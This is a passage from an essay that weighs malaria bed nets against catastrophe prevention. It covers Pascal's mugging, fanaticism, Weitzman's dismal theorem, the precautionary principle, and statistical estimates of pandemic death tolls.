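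Changing the prior can reverse the result. The middle of the prior could stay at 10 deaths averted per $100,000 while programmes differ by multiples, with two-thirds of them between about 3 and 32. If the estimate of 1,000 could easily be ten times too high or too low, the catastrophe programme is then expected to avert about 43 deaths per $100,000, twice as many as nets. If two-thirds of programmes instead lie between 1 and 100, it is expected to avert about 376.

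Karnofsky was right that rough estimates need a large discount, since even the most generous of these priors cuts the original 1,000 by more than 60%. But whether the discount makes nets the better choice depends on how common extremely effective programmes are, and a funder who has only studied health charities has little evidence about that.

### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky also wanted to block an argument in which a big enough promise outweighs any doubt. Bostrom (2009) presented it as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet's money is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected return is 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet. If he had named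 a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more.

If the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a promise of X has an error of X, Karnofsky's formula reduces to X ÷ (X² + 1). A promise of 10 is then worth 0.099 and a promise of 1,000 only 0.001, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This answer is attractive, but it depends on the same kind of prior that Ord rejected.

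In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed the simpler rule that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, they will probably end up poor or dead in pursuit of prizes they never win. He thinks each person can choose the threshold, within reason, and his own is 1 in 2 quadrillion, according to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. Earlier writers set it much higher. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk most people ignore.

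Any rule that ignores chances below a threshold can give bad advice when a risk is divided into small pieces. The chance of dying on a one-mile drive is about one in a billion, so a person who ignores such chances might never wear a seatbelt, though the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a 2025 defence of Monton's rule, answers that people should judge repeated choices together. That solves the seatbelt problem, but Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that every precise version of the rule either still lets tiny chances of huge prizes decide some choices or makes a person's preferences circular.

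### The other side of the dispute

Some philosophers think Pascal was right to give a mugger his wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward, or at least that refusing such gambles has worse implications than people realise. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000, which would certainly save one person from malaria if spent on bed nets. The donor could instead fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. The paper defines fanaticism as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the certain benefit.

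Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive but doubts that people's intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to absurd results. One way to reject it is to cap how much good there can be. An extra happy life then adds less if many people have already lived happily, so the right choice today could depend on how people lived in ancient Egypt.

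Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of weighing tiny chances of enormous benefits has implications that are hard to accept. They imagine a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Then he offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each looks like a good deal. After 693 trades her chance of getting the prize is about one in two. After 50,000 it is below 1 in 10²¹, so she will almost certainly die that night.

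She has three ways to avoid this result or live with it:

- She can refuse one of the trades. Beckstead and Thomas call this timid, because she turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- She can accept the final ticket as better than the first, which they call reckless.
- She can say that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

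They find both timidity and recklessness implausible, and are not inclined to give up transitivity either.

This gives little help to somebody who wants money to prevent pandemics or asteroid strikes. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* points out that fanaticism implies that any chance of an infinite benefit beats any finite benefit. A consistent fanatic would therefore neglect ordinary catastrophe prevention as well as bed nets, and spend everything on whatever had the best chance of producing infinite value.

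### Which real risks are small enough

A risk of 1% per decade, or the 1.85% per decade implied by Ord's estimates, is far too large for this dispute to apply. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a forum post, argues that any risk of one in a million or more is also too large, because people routinely guard against such risks and nobody thinks them foolish. Pilots train for engine failures, which happen about once in 400,000 flying hours and cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. An asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction may fall below the one-in-a-million threshold, since the post estimates its chance at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century.

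The numbers are much smaller for the effect of one donor's gift. A forum summary of the philosopher Petra Kosonen's paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives her estimates for $10,000. The last column shows each reduction in extinction risk multiplied by the 8 billion people alive now.

| Use of $10,000 | Cut in the risk of extinction this century | Expected lives saved among people alive now |
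|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | – | 2.5 |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 0.00016 |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 0.0000002 |

Buffon would ignore all three catastrophe gifts, while Monton's threshold rules out only the asteroid gift. Matheny's older figures imply that the same $10,000 would cut the asteroid risk by 1 in 4 trillion, which is above Monton's threshold.

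But a risk isn't small just because a gift has only a small effect on it. Tarsney (2023) observes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that humanity already has a substantial chance of disaster and a substantial chance of avoiding it. A donor to catastrophe prevention shifts a small amount of probability from one to the other, as a voter does in an election, rather than buying a minute chance of rescue from certain extinction. A rule that ignored such small shifts would also rule out small gifts to malaria charities. Fifty cents towards bed nets has about a 1-in-11,000 chance of saving a life, which is below Buffon's threshold. Government spending can also have a larger effect than a small gift. Kosonen thinks $1 billion for AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

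On these figures, nets save the most lives among people alive now, and this result doesn't require ignoring small probabilities. But it depends heavily on the AI row's assumption of a 0.1% chance that AI causes extinction this century. The median expert estimate that Kosonen cites is 50 times higher, which would raise the 0.8 lives to 40. There are serious doubts about the evidence for such estimates, and a theory of tiny probabilities doesn't settle them. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes known small chances, like those in a lottery, from small numbers that reflect ignorance about how the world works. A funder has more reason to distrust the second kind.

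### Identified and statistical victims

People often give more to save a particular person, such as a trapped miner, than to prevent one death among people they can't identify. Someone might argue from this that malaria victims matter more than the victims of a future pandemic, because they are real people already in danger.

The argument from identifiable victims fails for most of GiveWell's top charities, because prevention also saves statistical lives, and nobody learns which children would have died without it. Tuberculosis treatment does save patients whom a doctor can name. But a funder who always preferred such patients would treat one person rather than prevent two deaths at the same cost, even though the two who died would be just as real to their families.

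A better version of the argument is that the people in the greatest danger have the strongest claim to help. A season of malaria medicine costs about $6 and lowers a Nigerian child's chance of dying by about 1 in 500. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $50 for each of the world's 8 billion people and lowers each person's chance of dying by about 1 in 1,600 over ten years. On this view, a funder has a reason to help the child first, even if nobody knows the child's name. The example makes that reason look stronger than it is, because malaria medicine also saves more lives for the same money. The reason changes the decision only when a catastrophe measure would save more lives for the same money, and a funder who still helps the child first must then accept more deaths in total.

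### What would change a holder's mind

Karnofsky wants more evidence when somebody asks him for more money or effort, and he gives much more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis support it. In the earlier example, the log-normal prior shrank the catastrophe programme's estimate from 1,000 to 43. Four independent estimates of 1,000 would raise that figure to about 139. With the bell-curve prior, the programme would need nearly 100 such estimates to overtake bed nets. Estimates that all draw on the same survey of experts are not independent, so together they count for little more than one.

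Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the same comments that work against advanced biological weapons would be "a really good bet" if people understood the danger well enough to counter it. In 2011 he thought the danger was still too far off for anyone to do anything useful about it, apart from some basic precautions. A more detailed calculation would not have removed that obstacle.

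Supporters of a catastrophe programme can persuade somebody who puts present deaths first by showing measurable progress before any catastrophe happens, such as in how quickly a laboratory can turn a new virus's genome into a working vaccine. It also helps if similar disasters have happened before, because the estimate of the risk then does not rest on judgement alone. The programme would still have to match the best charities' cost per life saved after a fair discount for uncertainty.

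Requiring a randomised trial would be too strict. GiveWell sent $303 million in 2025, 71% of the money it directed, to programmes other than its top charities (GiveWell, 2026). Its work that year included research and advice to governments, which are harder to test than a pill or a bed net. A funder willing to pay for such work cannot reject pandemic preparedness just because nobody has run a trial of it.

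## The case for guarding against the worst outcomes

Some people would pay for pandemic preparedness even if bed nets averted more deaths on average for the same money. They think averages are the wrong guide to a risk that could ruin a whole society, because a ruined society cannot make up the loss in later years. They conclude that a government should decide how bad a disaster it can tolerate, spend enough to stay within that limit, and use averages only to allocate the remaining money.

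Homeowners and engineers often plan for the worst outcome rather than the average one. Suppose a $300,000 house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down each year. The expected loss is $300 a year, but many owners would pay $500 a year for insurance because they could not recover from losing the house. Taleb (2020), who writes about rare events and works in finance, notes that the Dutch design their dams for the highest sea levels, not the average. He also advises against crossing a river that is four feet deep on average, since parts of it may be much deeper.

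Insurance is an imperfect model for global risks. An insurer can rebuild one burnt house with the premiums from a thousand others, but after a global catastrophe there would be no outside group to pay for rebuilding. Humanity can therefore only make such a catastrophe less likely or easier to survive.

### The dismal theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for this position comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people today should give up to make the future safer. He found that a standard calculation can give an infinite answer, a result he called the dismal theorem. The argument has four steps.

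1. A dollar matters more to people who have less. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth 1 ÷ C^η to somebody with consumption C, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, the dollar is worth 4 times as much after consumption halves and 10,000 times as much after it falls to a hundredth.
2. Nobody knows how rich future people will be. If the logarithm of their consumption follows a bell curve of known width, extreme poverty is so unlikely that the expected value of an extra dollar to them is finite.
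3. In practice, analysts have to estimate the width, or scale, from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for the chance that the true width is larger than it looks, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution. It looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails, so extreme outcomes are far more likely.
4. With η at 2, every further tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 100 times more valuable. But in a Student-t based on about ten observations, eleven such falls are still roughly a third as likely as ten. Value rises faster than probability shrinks, so the expected value of an extra dollar to future people is infinite.

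More data move the point at which this happens further out, but no finite record contains enough extreme events to remove it.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed a minimum level of consumption below which society would not survive. That minimum depends on λ, which is like the value of a statistical life, but for a whole civilisation. If λ is 100, society would give up about 1% of its consumption to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of its own destruction. When η is 2, his assumptions imply that the share of consumption worth giving up to eliminate a probability p of destruction is pλ ÷ (1 + pλ). The table applies this formula to a 0.5% chance of destruction.

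| λ | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman valued one person's life at very roughly 100 times yearly consumption, and thought the value of civilisation was presumably much higher. Nobody knows how much higher, and how much weight to give future catastrophes depends heavily on that value.

### When the theorem applies

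The Yale economist Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that many uncertain situations do not meet the theorem's conditions. He set out a simpler version of the mathematics in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Suppose the chance that consumption falls to 1/x of its present level shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ x^α, where α is the tail exponent, and the harm from such a fall grows in proportion to x^(η − 1), where η measures aversion to risk. The expected harm is then finite as long as α is greater than η − 1, so a fat tail makes it infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Weitzman gets an infinite result more easily because he puts the fat tail in the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total collapse much more likely.

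Nordhaus then measured how far output per head fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, he estimated a tail exponent of 4.2, which would give an infinite expected loss only if η were at least 5.2. For falls of more than 70%, the exponent was about 2.4, so an η of 3.4 would be enough. That is within the range of 2 to 5 that *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) describes as usual in economics. But the most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and national records cannot show what would happen if every economy collapsed together.

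Nordhaus also thought the theorem had absurd implications. If $10 trillion would deflect a killer asteroid, then under the standard formula society should spend it even if the odds of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. This is the same problem as Pascal's mugging. Nordhaus's solution is to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Another weakness is that the theorem, like Posner's formula, ignores tractability, because it doesn't include any policy for reducing the risk.

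Nordhaus suggested a practical test. A city near an earthquake fault might first plan for once-a-century earthquakes, then for once-in-1,000-years earthquakes, and so on. If the safe building distance settles at around 100 metres, the city can ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, the city has the problem that Weitzman described. Nordhaus found no convincing evidence that climate change was such a case, partly because he thought ice-core records limited the possible warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to about 12°C.

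### Weitzman's answer

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount. But to remove the infinity, an analyst has to cut off or thin the tail somewhere, and the result depends on where. He later illustrated the problem in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) with two curves for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

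| Warming of at least | Probability, fat tail | Probability, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The two curves give the same probabilities for 3°C and 4.5°C of warming, but the fat-tailed curve's probability for 10°C is 20,000 times the other's. Weitzman argued that someone who cannot decide between two such forecasts should act more as if the fat-tailed one were true. A person who thinks each curve equally likely to be right should put the chance of 10°C at about 0.7%, which is half the fat-tailed curve's figure but 10,000 times the other's.

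Nordhaus had also suggested that governments could wait and change course if the danger grew. Weitzman doubted they could do so in time, because about 35% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there after a century and 20% after a thousand years.

The theorem's infinity comes from strong assumptions, as Nordhaus argued, but Weitzman was also right that removing it does not give a reliable number. The theorem is a good reason to distrust any estimate that leaves out the extremes, but it does not determine how much a government should spend. Weitzman admitted he could not say how much more caution it justified. He wanted more research on the worst cases and on emergency measures that could quickly make them less likely.

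### Ruin and the precautionary principle

Weitzman still calculates an average, though of welfare instead of deaths. Taleb rejects averages altogether for some risks. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide unless its safety is nearly certain. They would require its proponents to show that it is safe. They limit the rule to "ruin" problems, in which a whole system could fail for good, because a rule against every possible harm would lead to "paranoia and paralysis".

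The argument is that even a small risk of ruin becomes a near certainty if it is repeated often enough. If an activity has a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year, humanity has a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand years of it. On 26 January 2020, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb applied this argument to the new coronavirus in *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*. They wrote that individuals can take repeated risks because they will die anyway, but that a society must never risk ruin. They called for early limits on travel, arguing that these would "cost something" but that without them society would eventually lose everything, in this outbreak or a later one. Taleb added that pandemics have a tail exponent below 1, so even a very long record would not give a reliable average death toll.

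Any constant yearly risk of ruin, however small, makes ruin certain eventually, but the size of the risk still matters. If it is one in a million, humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving the first thousand years. How the risk changes also matters. If it is 1% in the first century and halves in each later one, humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving forever.

Deciding which risks could cause ruin also takes judgement. Taleb and his co-authors apply their rule to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear energy, whose possible harm they consider more limited and better understood. Weitzman, who was at least as worried about fat tails, thought a catastrophe from modified crops was extremely unlikely. Natural selection has already tested countless mutations, so he saw little reason to expect genes chosen to suit farmers to spread through the wild.

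### When the remedy is also dangerous

A common objection to precaution is that it can rule out the remedy as well as the danger. Weitzman asked whether his own reasoning would "freeze all progress" if taken too literally, and noted that nuclear power, storing carbon in the ocean floor and geoengineering have fat tails of their own. Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might stop runaway warming quickly and cheaply, but could also have severe side effects worldwide.

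Under the rule that Taleb and his co-authors propose, geoengineering would have to wait until someone had shown that it was safe. But continued warming might also cause irreversible harm worldwide, and nobody has shown that it is safe either. If both choices could lead to ruin, the rule gives no basis for choosing between them, and treating inaction as the safe option would be a mistake. A government would still have to compare the probability of ruin under each choice.

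The rule works better when the remedy can do only limited harm. Closing borders for a month is expensive but will not end civilisation, so someone who fears a ruinous pandemic has good reason to do it early. Collecting dangerous viruses to design vaccines is harder to judge, because one might escape and start the pandemic the vaccines were meant to stop.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), made the same objection to broad versions of the precautionary principle. But he accepts planning around the worst case when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, one option has a far worse possible outcome than the others, and avoiding that option costs comparatively little. These conditions seem sensible, and they exclude many hard cases. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle that risk. The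 conditions fit a moderately priced defence against an engineered pandemic much better, though they would not justify spending a third of national income on it.

### Several catastrophes at once

A government that wants to limit the worst case also has to decide which catastrophes to guard against. Martin and Pindyck show that it can choose the wrong set if it judges each catastrophe separately and pays for every measure whose benefits exceed its costs.

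Their simplest example has two catastrophes, each of which will halve future consumption unless society prevents it. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Consumption starts at 1, η is 2, and welfare is −(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later), so the number closest to zero is best.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
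| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

While both catastrophes threaten, society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent either one. Each measure costs 35%, so each looks worthwhile. But preventing one catastrophe makes the future twice as rich, and society would then give up only 33% to prevent the other, so it should stop after one. If each measure cost 30%, society should prevent both.

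Starting with the worst catastrophe can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, society would be willing to give up 50% of its consumption to prevent a large catastrophe, and preventing it costs about 33%. Society would give up 37.5% to prevent each of two smaller ones, which cost 20% each. If it could prevent only one, it should choose the large one. But the best plan is to prevent the two smaller ones and accept the risk of the large one, because preventing both costs 36% of consumption, barely more than preventing the large one alone. A government that began with the large one and then added others one at a time would never arrive at this plan.

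These effects are large because the costs are enormous. Martin and Pindyck agree that the ordinary cost-benefit rule works for projects that are small compared with the economy, unless there are very many of them. If hundreds of measures each cost 1.5% of consumption and brought benefits worth 2%, society should pay for only 17 with η at 2, and 6 with η at 4. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year, far below 1% of US national income, so this problem barely affects it.

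### Where the budgets differ

Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven real threats, including a climate catastrophe and bioterrorism. They converted deaths into lost consumption, counting the death of 1% of the population as at least as bad as a 5% loss of consumption. The third row of the table shows their probabilities multiplied by their average losses.

| | Climate catastrophe | Bioterrorism |
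|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.4% | 4% |
| Average loss of consumption if it happens | 20% | 3% |
| Expected loss added each year | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Share of consumption worth giving up to prevent it, η = 2 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Share of consumption worth giving up to prevent it, η = 4 | 18.0% | 7.9% |

Bioterrorism looks like the greater threat if we compare expected losses. With η at 2, bioterrorism and the climate catastrophe are about equally important, and with η at 4 the climate catastrophe is more than twice as important. The best policy also changes. With η at 2, society should prevent bioterrorism and storms but not the climate catastrophe, and with η at 4 it should do the reverse. Martin and Pindyck call their numbers speculative, but the example shows that a strong aversion to the worst outcomes moves money away from frequent, moderate disasters and towards rare, severe ones.

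Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes can move money away from bed nets. Suppose a government counts each death in a civilisation-ending catastrophe as ten times as bad as a death from malaria, because it also wants society to survive. If nets save a life for $5,000, the government would pay up to $50,000 per expected life saved from the catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $16,000 per expected life saved if it lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which is within that limit, but $80,000 if it lowered the risk by only 0.1 points, which is above it. So even a government that cares most about the worst case needs to know how much its spending reduces the risk.

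At the limit of $50,000 per life, spending $1 billion on preventing the catastrophe would lower the chance of 5 billion deaths by 1 in 250,000, saving an expected 20,000 lives. The same money would save 200,000 lives if spent on nets, as long as the charities could use it all without the cost per life rising above $5,000. A funder who compares expected deaths would buy the nets, while one who puts the worst case first could accept 180,000 more expected deaths to make the catastrophe slightly less likely.

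## Whether an average toll can be estimated: the epidemic record

Both funders in that example knew how far $1 billion would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Real funders would first have to estimate that chance, and for nuclear war or AI they have few or no past events to count. Epidemics are a better test of whether an expected annual death toll is meaningful, because written records of them go back some 2,500 years. If nobody can calculate a usable average from that record, averages for risks with shorter records deserve even less trust.

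### Seventy-two epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, listed 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 deaths, but a few enormous epidemics raise the mean to 4.9 million. The Black Death, the sixth-century plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza caused about 74% of the deaths. Excluding only the Black Death would lower the mean to 3.0 million.

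These are averages per epidemic, not per year. Cirillo and Taleb also scaled each toll up to today's population, which allows a rough yearly estimate. On that scale, the Black Death would have killed 2.7 billion people, and all 72 epidemics together would have killed 6.1 billion in about 2,450 years, or 2.5 million a year. The Black Death and the plague of Justinian account for four-fifths of this total, and without them the average is below 500,000 a year. It is doubtful whether they should count in full today. Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, point out that plague, the presumed cause of the Black Death, now causes only small outbreaks, although there are far more people to infect.

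### Why the average could be infinite

Cirillo and Taleb think the problem extends beyond a few outliers. They argue that the death tolls of large epidemics follow a power law, the kind of tail Nordhaus fitted to falls in output, in which the chance of more than x deaths shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ x^α. They report the inverse of α, ξ = 1.62, so α is about 0.62. The table compares this with two other exponents.

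| Tail exponent (α) | Chance that an epidemic which passes some toll also passes ten times that toll | What each tenfold range of tolls adds to the average, compared with the range below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 24% | 2.4 times as much |
| 1 | 10% | The same |
| 2 | 1% | A tenth as much |

With an exponent of 2, very large epidemics are so rare that they add little to the average toll. With an exponent of 0.62, epidemics that kill 10 million to 100 million people add 2.4 times as much to the average as those that kill 1 million to 10 million, and each further tenfold range adds 2.4 times as much as the one before. The total grows without limit, so the average is infinite. The average of a finite list of epidemics can still be calculated, but it will tend to rise as the list gets longer.

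The estimate of ξ is based on only the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, and its standard error is 0.52. A true value just below 1, which would make the average finite, is therefore well within the margin of error. Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data might bring the estimate below 1, but they would still not trust a sample average.

Cirillo and Taleb conclude that nobody should compare deaths from pandemics with deaths from car accidents, and that governments should plan for the largest possible epidemics instead of the average one. This fits the precautionary principle that Taleb defends elsewhere, and it would rule out putting pandemics and road crashes in the same table of expected deaths. Yet they go on to estimate an average.

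### Capping deaths at the world's population

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true average toll must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb account for this limit in three steps.

1. They replace each toll Y with a stretched toll, z = L − H × ln((H − Y) ÷ (H − L)), where L is the smallest toll in the list and H is the world's population, 7.7 billion. This barely changes any recorded epidemic. The Black Death goes from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. But a toll of 7.7 billion becomes infinite.
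2. They fit the power law to the stretched tolls, which have no upper limit.
3. They convert the fitted curve back into real tolls and calculate the average.

For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, which make up 35% of the list, the fitted curve gives an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the sample. When smaller epidemics are included, the average is about 7 million instead of 4.9 million. The curve gives higher averages because it allows for epidemics worse than any so far, which a sample average leaves out.

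The cap makes the average finite, but there are many ways to apply one. In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) tried several of these ways, keeping the exponent at 0.62 and setting the population at 8 billion. He used a slightly simpler power law than Cirillo and Taleb did, so his figure for their method is higher than theirs.

| How the power law ends | Average toll of epidemics above 200,000 deaths |
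|---|---|
| It fades out gradually, starting at around 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| It stops dead at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's method | 26.5 million |
| Every toll above 8 billion counts as exactly 8 billion | 29.9 million |
| Average in the historical record | 14.0 million |

The lowest figure is hard to reconcile with a recorded average of 14 million, but no epidemic has come close enough to the cap to show which of the other figures is right.

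Corral's sharpest criticism is that Cirillo and Taleb's method puts too much probability on the death of nearly everyone. The last of his four caps closely approximates theirs. Under it, an epidemic that passes 200,000 deaths has about a 1-in-700 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and this possibility accounts for 11 million of the average toll of 29.9 million. The 1-in-700 chance is a by-product of the formula, not an estimate based on how diseases spread.

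### A thinner tail that fits as well

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, had already questioned whether epidemic death tolls follow a power law. He fitted the same 72 tolls with a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average and forms a bell curve when each step on the scale is ten times the last. The lognormal fitted the whole list, whereas the power law fitted only epidemics above about 33,000 deaths.

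Corral then drew sets of 72 simulated epidemics from the lognormal and ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on them. The results looked just like those from the real data. He also found that the estimated exponent rises as smaller epidemics are left out, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000, and to more than 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal produces this kind of drift, whereas a true power law has the same exponent at every threshold. A power law fits the 21 largest epidemics well enough, but it also fits the largest events in the simulated sets, which Corral had drawn from a lognormal.

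The average depends heavily on which of the two curves is used. In 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral asked what final toll to expect from an epidemic that had already killed that many.

| Method | Expected final toll |
|---|---|
| Average of the 18 past epidemics with at least 1 million deaths | 21 million |
| Lognormal | 109 million |
| Power law with an exponent below 1 | Infinite |

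The lognormal has a thinner tail than the power law, but it still implies an average toll of 109 million deaths, five times the historical average. With Corral's fitted values, more than half of that figure comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive, so the lognormal needs a cap too. Corral called the figure exaggerated but warned that risks with a lognormal tail can still be enormous, so rejecting the power law would not reduce the risk from pandemics to the level of car accidents.

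Theory also gives a reason to expect a power law. An outbreak dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, but if each infects more than one, it may grow until too few people are left to infect. In a simple model, an average of exactly one produces a power law with an exponent of 0.5. People who see an epidemic growing tend to avoid one another, which could push the average down towards one and hold it there. Corral finds this plausible but highly idealised.

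Both sides use an incomplete list of epidemics. It contains one epidemic between the Japanese smallpox of 735 and the English sweating sickness of 1485, and eleven that began in 2008 or later. Corral names ten missing Spanish outbreaks that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by altering every toll by up to 20% and by deleting up to seven epidemics at random, 10,000 times each, and their estimate of ξ stayed above 1. But deleting known epidemics does not show how including the unknown ones would change the estimate.

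Restricting the list to the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000 hardly changes Corral's exponent, which suggests that the gaps in the list have little effect on estimates of how severity varies. They distort estimates of how often epidemics happen far more. The list implies one epidemic every two years since 2000 and one in seven centuries before 1485, and most of that difference must come from how many epidemics people recorded.

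### When the rate changes

The risk of pandemics changes over time, so Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated their frequency and severity separately. They compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and calculated the intensity, or deaths per year as a share of the world's population, of the 182 with known tolls and durations. The distribution of intensities had a tail exponent of 0.71, close to Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62. Marani and colleagues assumed that this distribution stays the same over time, but they let the number of new epidemics change from year to year because it had varied ninefold in the past.

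The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per 1,000 a year. Under the fitted curve, a new epidemic has about a 0.35% chance of being at least that intense. For events this rare,

yearly chance ≈ new epidemics per year × 0.35%

About three new epidemics a year would give Marani and colleagues' estimate of 1.1% for the years around 1918, and about 0.7 a year would give their estimate of 0.25% for today. The table's last column assumes a one-year epidemic that kills 5.7 per 1,000 of today's population, or 46 million people.

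| Rate of new epidemics | Average time between epidemics as intense as 1918 | Yearly chance | Expected annual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| As around 1918 | 91 years | 1.1% | 500,000 |
| Constant since 1600 | 235 years | 0.43% | 190,000 |
| As in 2000–2019 | 400 years | 0.25% | 110,000 |
| Three times the 2000–2019 rate | 127 years | 0.79% | 360,000 |

The same disease in the same population can thus cause an expected 110,000 or 500,000 deaths a year, depending only on how often new epidemics start. An analyst who assumed a constant rate would overstate today's risk by about 70% and understate the risk in 1918 by more than half. The journal later published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), which is relevant to anyone who needs the exact figures.

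One weakness of the 400-year figure is that it combines the frequency of new epidemics today with their severity before most modern medicine. Marani and colleagues left every epidemic after 1945 out of the severity estimate because vaccines and treatments had ended many of them, and the researchers wanted to measure how diseases behave without such help. They also left out ongoing epidemics, such as HIV. If vaccines now save many of the people who would once have died, the true interval is longer. Air travel tends to shorten it, since it spreads infections before anybody detects them.

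The tripled rate is a scenario, not a forecast. Marani and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found that new diseases were emerging more often, partly through environmental change. Bell and colleagues dispute that reading of the evidence. They note that Jones and colleagues (2008), often cited for an accelerating rate, found that emergence peaked in the 1980s and had fallen by 2004. Better tests also let doctors identify diseases they would once have mistaken for something else, so the number of new diseases appears to grow faster than it does.

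### From 720,000 deaths a year to 2.5 million

Several groups have estimated expected annual deaths directly. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, put the toll from influenza pandemics at 720,000 a year. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (first published by the Center for Global Development in 2023), put the toll from respiratory pandemics at 2.5 million a year.

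| | Fan and colleagues | Madhav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A curve fitted to moderate and severe pandemics | 100,000 simulated versions of next year |
| Pandemic influenza | 720,000 | 1.6 million |
| New coronaviruses | Not included | 890,000 |
| Total | 720,000 | 2.5 million |

Half of the gap exists because Fan and colleagues counted only influenza. The rest is disagreement about influenza itself, from which Madhav and colleagues expect more than twice as many deaths.

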